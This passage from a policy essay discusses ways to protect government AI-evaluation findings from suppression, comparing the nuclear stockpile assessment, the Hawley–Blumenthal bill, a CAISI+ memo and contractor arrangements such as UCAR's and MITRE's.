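Direct reporting to Congress would protect findings too secret to publish. The yearly nuclear stockpile assessment is the obvious model, since officials must pass on the laboratory directors' judgments unchanged. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is weaker because the energy secretary would write the plan that Congress receives and could leave out an awkward result. The memo on CAISI+ calls for annual reports to Congress, but its most distinctive proposal is a direct line from CAISI's director to the president and the National Security Council. That would get an urgent warning past a reluctant commerce secretary, but would not help if the president wanted to suppress it.

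Congress could impose these duties on CAISI as easily as on a contractor. A contractor might be better able to enforce them, because it could go to court, as UCAR did. Commerce could also give an AI laboratory a cooperative agreement like UCAR's instead of the kind of procurement contract it gave MITRE. The operator would still have to be willing to sue the agency that paid its staff.
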